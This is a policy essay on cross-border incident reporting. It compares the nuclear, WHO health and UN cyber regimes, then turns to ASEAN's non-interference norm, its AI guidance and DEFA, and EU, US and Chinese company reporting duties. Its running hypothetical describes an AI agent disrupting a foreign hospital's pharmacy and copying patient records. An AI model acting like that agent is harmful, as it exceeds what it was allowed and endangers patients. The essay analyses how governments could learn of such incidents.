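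In November 2002, people in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with a new and sometimes fatal pneumonia, later named SARS. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard rumours, but China did not officially report the outbreak to it until 11 February 2003, when there were already about 300 cases. Chinese rules then treated such outbreaks as state secrets until the health ministry announced them. In April a retired military surgeon revealed that hospitals in Beijing had many more SARS patients than the government admitted, and the health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts. The outbreak killed almost 800 people.

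As with Chernobyl, there was no clear duty to report, because the International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005, WHO's member states replaced that list with a rule that can apply to any disease, including new ones.

Under the procedure described in WHO's *Reporting events*, a government has 48 hours to assess an event on its territory by answering four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations. If the answer to at least two of them is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours. The *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* lists four diseases for which a government must report even a single case, without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, influenza of a new subtype and SARS.

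Suppose an official in Beijing had worked through the questions on 31 December 2019, when the health commission in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia, seven of them severe.

- *Is the public health impact serious?* Probably yes, because several patients were in a bad state and doctors could not name the disease.
- *Is the event unusual or unexpected?* Yes, because the cause was unknown.
- *Is there a significant risk of international spread?* This was arguable. Wuhan has an international airport, but the commission said it had found no clear evidence that the disease passed between people.
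- *Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?* Yes. WHO's guidance tells officials to answer yes if similar events led to restrictions in the past, and SARS had.

China could fairly safely have answered yes to three of the questions, which was more than enough to require it to notify WHO. It had 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notice, so the deadline was 3 January at the latest. According to WHO's *IHR Brief No. 2*, the notice should have included laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures taken.

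Under the fourth question, the prospect of foreign restrictions is a reason to report, but it is also a government's best reason to stay silent.

The 24 hours also start only when the state has completed its own assessment. Under Article 6, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, they run from the "assessment of public health information". Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, when a case of a disease on the fixed list is confirmed, the British contact office gets approval from the health ministry and notifies WHO within 24 hours of the confirmation. If officials strongly suspect the disease but are waiting for laboratory results, they may discuss it with WHO but do not have to.

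### How WHO can act on a rumour

The 2005 regulations allow WHO to use reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as doctors, journalists, laboratories or other states. WHO must then ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. WHO can offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

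WHO's power to request information from a state is probably the part of the health rules most useful for AI. It gives states a reason to report early, since WHO may find out anyway, and it lets a foreign government get an answer without making its own accusation. States have accepted the procedure for these requests, so a claim of interference would be weak.

Governments still protected some secrets. The regulations contain no general exception for national security. But when the United States accepted them in 2006, it attached an understanding that it would not consider reporting a health risk in another country practicable if the report would undermine the operations of American forces.

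### The first weeks of COVID-19

WHO learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 without a formal notification from China. Its office in China found the health commission's announcement online, and its headquarters picked up a report from a network of disease experts. Confidential instructions to Wuhan's hospitals had leaked on social media the day before. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided details of 44 cases on 3 January.

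If one counts from 31 December, China therefore came close to meeting the notification deadline, though it took more than 24 hours to answer WHO's request. The case for a breach is stronger for the following weeks, because the regulations also require a state to keep sending accurate and sufficiently detailed information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team of scientists released it without official permission. On 20 January a Chinese government expert confirmed that the disease spread between people.

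The delay seems to have had mostly domestic causes. Local officials did not want to report bad news during a season of political meetings, the police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and the national health authority restricted what laboratories could publish. Objections to foreign meddling became prominent later. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins in April 2020, China denounced the idea as political manipulation, and in 2021 it rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of research there. The Chinese government resisted an inquiry into causes much more openly than it had resisted giving a warning.

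The first information still reached WHO after days, rather than the months it took with SARS. This was only partly because of the regulations. Social media and better disease monitoring had also made secrecy harder.

Reporting promptly can also harm the state that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from the region. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at detecting variants. WHO can advise against such restrictions but cannot stop them. B could create a similar problem by banning all AI products from A after a single honest report.

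### The 2024 amendments

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. They added a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", required each state to designate an authority to coordinate its work under them, and set up financing arrangements. They kept the basic duty to notify within 24 hours.

Amendments to the regulations bind every party that does not object in time. WHO (2024) gave governments until 19 July 2025 to reject a set of amendments or make reservations, and gave the few states not bound by an earlier set until 19 March 2026. WHO's assembly expressly recognised the right to reject them or make reservations in the resolution adopting the amendments.

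The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that states accepting them would hand power in health emergencies to an unelected international body that could order lockdowns. This was an exaggeration, because WHO's recommendations are not binding. His argument was plainly about sovereignty over measures at home, not about whether a government should tell others about an outbreak. States that rejected the amendments kept their older duty to notify. A would likewise find it easier to accept a treaty that required only warnings than one that gave an international body a say over what A did about its companies.

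### A telephone list for cyberattacks

No global treaty requires a state to warn others of a cyberattack. Governments have instead set up a directory where each can list a diplomatic and a technical contact. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to UN expert reports of 2013 and 2015. A UN working group agreed on the directory in 2022 and opened it in May 2024.

Concerns about sovereignty slowed the work. Dominioni reports that Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned against using such measures to interfere in internal affairs, and that the United States and China were among the states that hesitated at first over issues such as cost, overlap with regional lists and respect for sovereignty. Later, some states objected to adding a platform for sharing information in real time, or to using the directory to judge each other's conduct. Governments resolved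 these concerns by keeping the measures voluntary and adding small practical steps one at a time.

The objection persists. At a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026, Cuba said that confidence-building measures must respect sovereignty and non-interference, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript. But in the same statement, Cuba said it had named its own contacts for the directory. Its government has joined the directory and treats non-interference as a condition on how states use it.

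The directory has grown since its launch, when Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) counted 92 member states. *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, puts the number at more than 120 by October 2025, which is well over half of the UN's members.

UNIDIR (2023) had found that contact details in older directories could go out of date, so the UN now sends test messages every six months. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that in December 2024, 179 of the 281 registered contacts, or about 64 per cent, replied within the 48 hours allowed. In 20 of the 112 states then taking part, nobody replied. The UN official who presented the figures noted that Christmas was close. However, attacks also happen during holidays, and 48 hours would be a long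 time for a hospital pharmacy to wait for a reply.

In March 2025 the UN also ran the first exercise, in which contacts exchanged information about a fictional attack. Tests and exercises show that contacts can reach each other, but a government may still not want to use the directory. Argentina told the July 2026 meeting that the directory's success depends on states trusting it enough to use it when they need it. Australia warned against overwhelming contact points with requests, and Vanuatu pointed out that in a small country the same few officials have to run several such networks.

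Earlier experience between Russia and the United States supports Argentina's point. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* reports that President Putin, after meeting President Biden in June 2021, said Russia had fully answered American enquiries about cyber incidents while the United States had ignored all of Russia's. This is one side's account from a Russian think tank, and Washington had its own complaints about Russia's cooperation. Both governments could contact each other, but they disagreed over the replies.

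Technicians have cooperated for longer and less formally. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) help organisations deal with attacks, and many countries have a national one. The first began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of computers. Their main international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. The teams exchange details such as the addresses attackers use and the traces attackers leave in files. Under a common labelling system, the sender marks each message with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share it.

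Tonga gave the July 2026 meeting an example that resembles the case of the hospital in B. When attackers hit Tonga's health system in 2025, its existing relationships with partners brought rapid help, and Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later publicly named those responsible. Tonga credited the trust that the region's technicians had built over a decade, so B could not expect the same help from a team in A that it had never spoken to. Tonga's partners also had no reason to protect the attackers, whereas A might well want to protect a company.

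### The three systems compared

| | Nuclear accidents | Epidemics | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | Two of four criteria, or one case of a listed disease | None; each state decides |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with details to follow promptly | 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify; 24 for a first reply to WHO | None for incidents; 48 hours for test messages |
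| Outside detection | Good: instruments abroad can measure a release and often trace it | Fairly good: travellers carry the disease abroad, and doctors and journalists talk | Partial: victims see the damage but often not who caused it |
| Secrecy exception | Weapons accidents are voluntary; other data may be confidential | No general exception; the United States declared a limited military one | None needed, because states may withhold anything |
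| Sanction | None; states can opt out of binding dispute settlement | None; WHO may tell other states what it knows | None |

States have binding duties to report nuclear accidents and epidemics, which outsiders have a decent chance of discovering themselves, while reporting cyberattacks is voluntary. A government that expects discovery loses little by promising to report, and it gains the same promise from other governments. Enforcement cannot explain the difference, because none of the three systems penalizes a state for failing to report.

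Factors other than visibility probably matter too. Reactor accidents are unintended, but governments carry out many cyberattacks themselves and are unlikely to promise to announce their own operations. The nuclear and health reporting duties also followed disasters that frightened many countries at once, while the cyber directory came out of years of routine diplomacy. Military secrecy can prevent a reporting duty even where detection is possible. For example, governments kept the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, though foreign instruments can sometimes detect them.

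### What outsiders can see of an AI incident

B can see that the hospital's pharmacy has stopped working, and the technicians can read the commands that the agent sent. The Swedish experts could tell from the radioactive substances that a reactor had failed, and a laboratory can identify a virus from its genes, but it is much harder to trace commands sent from a rented server. B's position is closest to that of a victim of a cyberattack, and states have accepted weaker duties for cyberattacks than for nuclear accidents or epidemics.

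Other AI incidents would leave nothing for B to see. If thieves copy a model from a company's servers, the data in other countries looks the same as before. It also looks the same after a near miss inside a developer's own network, so the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

Even the developer may see only part of an incident. Gomez and colleagues describe cases in which a company observes the dangerous event but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. Suppose someone in B uses a model from A to help make a biological weapon. The company may have a record of the conversation, while B's hospitals see only patients with a strange illness, and neither can recognise the whole incident without the other's information. In an ordinary epidemic, by contrast, one government can usually collect both the cases and the evidence of where they came from.

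This weakens a common argument from older industries to AI. Ortega models his proposed American reporting law on domestic rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that accidents in all these fields could kill thousands of people. That danger is a good reason to want reports, but it does not make reports between states likely. An American regulator can inspect a reactor operator that stays silent, whereas B's government has no such power over a developer in A.

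Because B cannot detect incidents in A with its own measurements, a duty to warn would be more valuable to B but also harder to enforce. A could sign a treaty and report only the incidents that had already become public, and other governments would find it hard to prove a breach. Visibility would not solve everything either. Southeast Asian countries can see the smoke from their neighbours' forest fires but have struggled to stop it.

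One response would be to list AI incidents that states must always report, as WHO does for certain diseases. Gomez and colleagues follow WHO's list in identifying events, such as the theft of an AI model, that should raise an alarm before anyone has shown harm. A could not then argue that a listed event was too minor to report. But a list helps only after someone has noticed the event and told the government, and with AI that person will usually work for the developer.

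WHO's use of unofficial reports addresses more of the problem. Much of what the world first learned about SARS and the outbreak in Wuhan came from insiders, including doctors and whoever leaked the instructions sent to hospitals. An AI incident could similarly come to light through a company's employees, the firm that rents out its servers, a customer or an independent researcher. An international body could take such a report to A's government and require an initial reply within 24 hours, without having to verify the report first.

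Such a body would face difficulties that WHO does not. Anyone could send it false reports about a competitor, and few outsiders could check them without that competitor's logs. The UN's cyber directory connects governments, so it offers no direct route to those logs. According to Dominioni, states including China and the United States were cautious about proposals for separate private-sector contacts. Most frontier developers are based in those two countries, so a request from B would have to pass through one of their governments before reaching the engineers who know what the agent did.

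## How non-interference shapes regional cooperation on AI

Governments should find it easier to share warnings within a region than worldwide, because neighbours deal with each other constantly and their technicians often know one another. Southeast Asia is a hard test of this idea because the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) treats non-interference as one of its basic principles. ASEAN's AI documents do not appear to oblige anyone to report an incident. Although non-interference is the obvious explanation, it may not be the main obstacle, because the same governments signed a binding treaty on smoke from forest fires in 2002 that includes duties to share information.

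### The treaty, the Charter and consensus

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in 1967, a year after Indonesia ended an undeclared war against the new state of Malaysia. Most of the five were also fighting communist rebels and feared that outsiders would support them. A promise to leave each other's governments alone made it possible for the five countries to cooperate.

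ASEAN's members made non-interference a binding treaty commitment in 1976. The principles of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation include "non-interference in the internal affairs of one another" and every state's right to exist free from outside interference, subversion or coercion. The treaty also provides for a High Council of ministers, which can recommend solutions to disputes only if the parties accept its involvement. The members have never convened it. The ASEAN Charter, in force since December 2008, repeats the commitment to non-interference and bases decisions on "consultation and consensus". At their summit in May 2026, the leaders again pledged to settle disputes peacefully in line with both texts, according to the chair's statement from ASEAN (2026).

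Non-interference mainly discourages criticism. In 1998 Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed that ASEAN members openly discuss each other's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours, and only the Philippines supported him. If A and B were both members, B would probably lose a good deal of goodwill by complaining publicly about the agent.

Consensus makes it hard to agree on binding rules. A proposal passes without a vote if no member objects firmly enough to stop it, so the most reluctant government largely decides how strict a rule can be. That government may object out of concern for the cost or for its own companies, and it can block a rule without mentioning sovereignty.

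Sanctions are even harder, because the Charter has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. In 2006 an advisory group of senior statesmen proposed such a procedure, along with voting when consensus failed, but the governments adopted neither. A serious breach of the Charter goes to the leaders' summit, where the accused government has a seat and can object to any penalty.

ASEAN members have occasionally bent these rules. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters, the other leaders excluded its commander from their October summit over his government's objections. An AI incident would have to be very bad to provoke a similar response. B could more usefully quote the ASEAN Charter, which calls for "enhanced consultations" on matters that seriously affect ASEAN's common interest, because A could then hardly claim that a private question about a hospital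 went against ASEAN's principles.

### What the AI instruments require

ASEAN's first guide on AI governance and ethics, published in February 2024, advises organisations on commercial uses of traditional AI, which sorts or predicts things but does not generate text or images. The guide is voluntary and does not change national law. But it advises developers and deployers to consider the legal requirements of each country where they deploy a system, so a company in country A that followed the guide would have to consider country B's law when deploying a system there. The guide also recommends a regional working group on AI governance.

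ASEAN's expanded 2025 guide, on generative AI, makes incident reporting one of nine areas for regional policy. It distinguishes between reports of weaknesses before an incident, reports by employees within a company, and reports to outsiders such as regulators, users, customers or business partners. It does not cover notification between governments. Its one recommendation on incident reporting is that ASEAN explore a "common understanding" of how organisations define, track, document and report incidents, with reference to the OECD's definitions and existing cybersecurity terms. It also advises scaling any reporting to the incident's severity.

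A common understanding would at most keep A and B from disagreeing over what counts as an incident. The security chapter of ASEAN's expanded guide comes closer to what the hospital needs. It recommends that cybersecurity authorities, AI safety institutes, companies and researchers regularly exchange information on attack methods and past cases. These exchanges would help B prepare for the next agent, but B would not learn from them tonight that one is in its hospital.

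In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders endorsed an AI Safety Network proposed by Malaysia. It is meant to connect national bodies for research, training and the exchange of good practice, and it cannot require governments or companies to report to it. The network could still help in an emergency if its members get to know each other well enough to call one another, which is roughly how computer emergency response teams began to cooperate.

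The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), by contrast, is binding. Members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation, and it enters into force 180 days after signing, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. That would be mid-May 2027, though governments must also complete domestic procedures. An official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify it. Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026) notes that Timor-Leste, which took part in the signing, still has to complete its accession.

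Most of the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) concerns trade. When negotiators finished in May, ASEAN (2026) listed subjects including electronic payments, digital identity, data governance, cybersecurity cooperation and emerging technologies such as AI, but did not mention incident reporting. The negotiators had never set out to write strict AI rules. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to help regulators work together as the technology changed. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, describes the AI part as a framework for cooperation on ethical development. A duty to report incidents would have gone well beyond this, and officials would probably have announced it.

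After an incident, the agreement's rules on data flows may still give a company in A a clearer legal basis for sending logs to a hospital in B. But according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the agreement allows exceptions for members' concerns, which may relate to privacy, business confidentiality or national security. An AI agent's logs could raise all three concerns.

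The agreement also protects companies from having to disclose source code, according to JETRO. Some other trade agreements offer similar protection but let a regulator demand code for a specific investigation. Even without such an exception, the clause would not stop the company from telling B which agent was in the hospital and how to shut it down.

| Instrument | Status | What it provides on incidents | Who must report to whom |
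|---|---|---|---|
| Guide of 2024 | Voluntary advice to organisations | Advice on managing risks | Nobody |
| Expanded guide of 2025 | Recommendations to ASEAN policymakers | Work towards a common understanding of reporting | Nobody |
| AI Safety Network | Cooperation between national bodies | A place to exchange research and good practice | Nobody |
| DEFA | Binding agreement, due to take effect in 2027 | Cooperation on AI and cybersecurity | No duty in ASEAN's official summary |

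### Smoke from Indonesia

In 1997, fires in Indonesia, many of them lit to clear land for plantations, covered Singapore and large parts of Malaysia in smoke. Five years later, ASEAN's members signed the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution. Under the agreement, a state where haze originates must respond promptly when an affected state requests relevant information. Each party must also monitor fires on its territory and regularly send the data to a regional centre without being asked. The members agreed to both duties even though the region's norm of non-interference is supposed to rule them out.

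Non-interference did influence the text of the agreement. Foreign firefighters may help only with the consent of the state where the fires are burning. Governments must settle disputes by consultation and negotiation, and the agreement provides for no court or penalties.

The agreement took effect in November 2003 without Indonesia, the source of most of the smoke. Indonesia's parliament rejected ratification in 2008 and approved it only in September 2014, the last of the ten members to do so. Concern about sovereignty contributed to the delay, as did resentment that the neighbours wanted clean air from Indonesia but did little about illegally cut timber reaching their markets, and that Malaysian and Singaporean companies owned many of the plantations. Helena Varkkey, a Malaysian political scientist, puts much of the blame for the haze on close ties between plantation companies and officials.

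Data sharing was also slow and selective. Members signed the agreement to establish the regional centre only in 2023, and until then ASEAN's secretariat and a weather centre in Singapore did part of its work. Satellites can detect fires whether or not Indonesia cooperates, so Singapore could see where the land was burning. But it also needed to know who held the land, much as the technicians in B can read the agent's commands but need the name of its operator.

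In 2013 ASEAN's leaders approved a monitoring system under which governments would share maps of plantation holdings. Indonesia and Malaysia then cited legal obstacles to releasing the maps. In 2015 Singapore again asked Indonesia for the names of companies suspected of causing fires, but did not get them. These refusals had more to do with domestic law and the interests of companies than with a principle that neighbours may not ask for information, since the governments had already agreed to share the maps.

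Sovereignty became the main objection when Singapore tried to enforce its own rules. A 2014 Singaporean law makes companies liable for causing haze in Singapore even if they burn land abroad. When the authorities pursued a director of an Indonesian company under this law in 2016, Indonesia's environment ministry objected that fires in Indonesia came under Indonesian jurisdiction. B should expect a similar reaction if it tried to question or punish the managers of the company in A. Asking for the company's name would be less provocative, but the haze record suggests that B might not get an answer to that either.

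Haze is an imperfect comparison for AI incidents because it returns in many dry seasons and everyone downwind can smell it, which gave Indonesia's neighbours time and evidence to press for a treaty. But the treaty shows that ASEAN states can accept binding duties to share information despite their norm of non-interference. The norm helped keep those duties weak, and governments failed to fulfil them partly because of other interests.

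### The regional response team

ASEAN has had more success with sharing information among technicians. The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) opened in Singapore in October 2024 to connect the members' national teams. In the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), the members pledged to strengthen cooperation through this team and "facilitate the timely sharing of information related to cyber incident response".

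This would be B's best way to get help within the region. B's national team could send the address of the rented server and the list of commands to its counterpart in A through an existing network, without accusing anyone or deciding whether the event counted as an AI incident.

The team supports the national teams, which keep control of what they share. A's technicians may readily share an attacker's address but be much more careful if it belongs to a well-connected local company. The arrangement also has a gap for AI. When a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, there has been no break-in, so a cybersecurity team might reasonably conclude that the case is not its job. Still, the members created a permanent body for exchanging information on incidents while keeping non-interference in their Charter, so the norm does not prevent voluntary sharing.

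### Other reasons for weak rules

If non-interference does not prevent duties to share information, ASEAN's caution on AI needs further explanation. One reason is that its members differ enormously in capacity. Singapore has an AI safety institute and a large cybersecurity agency, and Vietnam passed a general law on AI in December 2025, while poorer members have few people who could investigate an AI system. Gan told The Straits Times that differences in infrastructure, regulation and business readiness would make even DEFA hard to implement. If incidents had to be reported within a day, a small ministry could miss the deadline the first time the rule applied.

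Unequal capacity between states explains long transition periods and offers of training better than it explains the absence of any duty to share information on incidents. Forwarding a company's report to a neighbour takes little expertise, although the neighbour needs considerably more to receive it at any hour and know how to respond.

Another explanation is that Southeast Asia has hardly any frontier developers. The region's best-known language models, such as Singapore's SEA-LION, Thailand's ThaiLLM and Vietnam's PhoGPT, mainly serve local languages that foreign models handle less well. ASEAN's expanded guide leaves frontier risks for "future consideration" and describes the most advanced models as not widespread in the region. If a model's developer is in the United States or China, a promise between Thailand and Malaysia to warn each other will often not cover the people who know most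 about the model.

However, an ASEAN member can be an origin state without having a frontier developer, because a local company may operate an agent that runs on a foreign model. The rented server may well be in the region too, since Johor in southern Malaysia has become one of Asia's busiest locations for data centres. States can also accept a strict duty more easily when they have no local industry it would affect. In 1995 the Southeast Asian states, none of which had nuclear weapons, agreed to keep their region free of them, in a treaty that requires members to report significant events affecting it and lets one member request a fact-finding mission to another. A duty to report accidents in frontier training would similarly require nothing of most of them today, because they have no frontier developers.

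Governments may also fear that strict rules would drive investors away. The EU-ASEAN Business Council's *DEFA Draft Text Suggestions* (2025), from a lobby group for European companies, called for "business-friendly regulations" so that ASEAN would remain the top choice for investment. Governments seem to have been receptive to business concerns, though a lobby's request does not prove what motivated them. ASEAN asked companies including Meta, IBM and Google to comment on a draft of its 2024 guide, and its expanded guide recommends a "pro-innovation" response and repeatedly warns against disclosing proprietary information.

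The fear of losing investment is probably the best explanation for the light treatment of companies. Non-interference gives Malaysia no reason to avoid a law requiring Malaysian companies to report incidents to the Malaysian government, because such a law doesn't interfere in any other country's affairs. Competition with Thailand and Vietnam for data centres might give it a reason. The fear of losing investment explains less about why governments don't tell each other about incidents, because a confidential call between national teams would do investors little harm unless the news leaked.

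Even so, the norm of non-interference may well have discouraged anyone from proposing that governments notify each other, in which case there would be no refusal on record. ASEAN's expanded guide comes closest to the norm in its advice on data, which is to respect the members' different regulations and "data sovereignty rules". It doesn't give that reason for its modest recommendation on incidents. On this evidence, non-interference is at most a contributing cause. Consensus is more important because it lets every government act on whatever worry it has.

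### The European Union and the African Union

The European Union can pass binding AI rules over a member's objection because its members have given up part of their control. It adopted the AI Act in 2024 under a procedure that requires the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the population. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. Together with a fourth state they could have blocked the law, but none of them could have done so alone, whereas in ASEAN a single firm objection could have been enough. All the governments backed the final compromise in February 2024.

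The AI Act also applied without national ratification, so no parliament could hold it up as Indonesia's did with the haze agreement. Companies must report serious incidents to public authorities, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that fails to carry out EU law. The EU developed these powers over some seventy years of economic integration, and they predate its plans to regulate AI. The EU is also richer than ASEAN, and access to its market is worth more to developers, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of non-interference.

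The African Union is a better comparison, because it shares many of ASEAN's practical problems but has a weaker form of the norm. Its founding act of 2000 forbids members to interfere in each other's internal affairs, but gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Its assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, and the Union regularly suspends members after coups. Leaders have been reluctant to intervene, however. In January 2016 they declined to send a force to Burundi against its government's wishes, although the Union's security council had authorised one the month before.

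Non-interference is probably not the main reason for ASEAN's voluntary approach, because the African Union, which applies the principle less strictly, has not gone noticeably further on AI. Its Continental AI Strategy of 2024 recommends policies to governments but does not bind them. Members adopted a binding convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

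The comparison has limits, since a right to intervene to stop a genocide is weak evidence of whether a government would report AI incidents. But Africa also has few frontier developers and wide gaps in capacity, and many of its governments want foreign investment in data centres. These shared conditions explain the voluntary AI policies in both regions at least as well as the norm of non-interference does, because that norm is much stricter in one region than in the other.

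### Should ASEAN adopt binding rules?

Supporters of binding rules can start from the gap in the table above. No AI document that ASEAN has adopted entitles B to an answer from A about the attack on B's hospital. *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (China Daily, 2026) reports that, before members signed DEFA, analysts said the agreement's real test would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies like AI. A treaty that speeds up payments and data flows between eleven countries will also make it easier for a faulty AI agent to do business in all of them.

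ASEAN's size is another argument for a common reporting rule. GovInsider's *ASEAN member states come to agreement on DEFA* puts the bloc's population at roughly 700 million and ranks its economy fifth in the world. A foreign developer can ignore a request from Laos more easily than a common condition for the whole market. Companies might also prefer one reporting form to eleven, provided that the common rule replaced national rules rather than adding to them.

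Opponents can reply that consensus would produce a weak rule that looked like a strong one. According to CNA, Gan said the difficulty with DEFA was finding a text "sufficiently ambitious and at the same time acceptable to all member countries". The result left members a good deal of freedom. techUK, a British trade association, noted that Indonesia kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports, and warned companies not to expect uniform rules. An AI treaty with similar exceptions might allow a government to withhold exactly the incidents that mattered, and B might stop looking for other sources because it expected to be told.

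Treaties are also slow. DEFA took more than three years from the start of negotiations to signature, and the most important state joined the haze agreement twelve years after it was signed. Definitions of AI incidents are still changing, so a treaty that fixed them in 2027 could be out of date before every parliament had ratified it. A voluntary guide is easier to revise. ASEAN expanded its first AI guide to cover generative AI within a year.

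Making the duty too broad would also be dangerous. Governments in several member states have used laws on false online information against their critics, and ASEAN's expanded guide lists disinformation and deepfakes among the main risks of generative AI. If these counted as reportable incidents, a government could demand that its neighbours identify the people behind a satirical video, and non-interference would rightly protect those people.

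These objections are strong against a general AI treaty but much weaker against a short duty to warn. Members could promise to notify each other when an AI system operating from their territory threatens hospitals, power supplies or other essential services in another member state. The promise could leave out content. The national response teams could send the warnings, so poorer members would not need a new agency. DEFA would let members that are ready start the project and others join later.

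Even then, A's government could pass on only what its companies had told it.

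## What companies must report at home, and whether it can be passed abroad

A warning from state A to state B depends on four steps. Someone at the company must notice what the AI agent did, the company must tell an agency in A, officials there must recognise the event as serious, and one of them must contact B. Any of these steps can fail even if nobody objects to foreign interference. Most reporting laws deal only with the second step, the company's report to its own government.

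AI incidents can be hard to notice. Developers filter what goes into and comes out of their models, run slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and search stored logs from time to time. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. They add that the signs of an incident are often scattered among several firms. In the hospital case, the model's developer might see a series of ordinary commands, the operator might see an update that took longer than usual, and the firm that rents out the server might see nothing.

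### Five reporting duties

Once a company has noticed an incident, five main duties may apply in the EU, the United States and China.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | In practice from December 2027 |
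| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Since January 2026 |
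| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | From January 2027 |
| China's measures on cybersecurity incidents | A cybersecurity incident above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | The internet regulator, or a sector regulator and the police | Since November 2025 |

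### The European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or keep an electricity grid safe. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* says that a provider without all the facts can send an incomplete report first, and that the authorities may order measures such as a recall within seven days of receiving it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reporting is meant to serve as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns.

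That system will start late because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not repeal Article 73, but a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules that define those systems take effect. The Commission had justified the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards, and sovereignty was not a reason for it.

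The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The amended text, which the European Commission has put online as *Article 73*, names the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) as an alternative to the national authorities. This mainly affects companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

Even after 2027, Article 73 has a gap for harm outside the EU. It requires providers to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business if the exact place is unknown. But suppose a company in Lyon sells a high-risk system to a hospital in Lagos and the system harms patients there. The place is known, and it is not in a member state. The company could plausibly conclude that it had nobody to report to under Article 73, and the French government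 might never hear of the case.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and it does not limit this duty to incidents in a particular place. The Omnibus did not change it. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Most large Western developers signed this voluntary code in 2025, although Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. The five-day limit covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief can use to run a copy of the model.

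If either article covered the agent in the hospital, it would probably be Article 55. A program that updates software is not on the list of high-risk uses unless it serves a safety function, but the model behind it may well pose systemic risk. It is less clear whether the incident was serious. The pharmacy outage was reversible, but the copying of patient records might count as a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If it did, the model's provider would have 15 days to report it under the Code.

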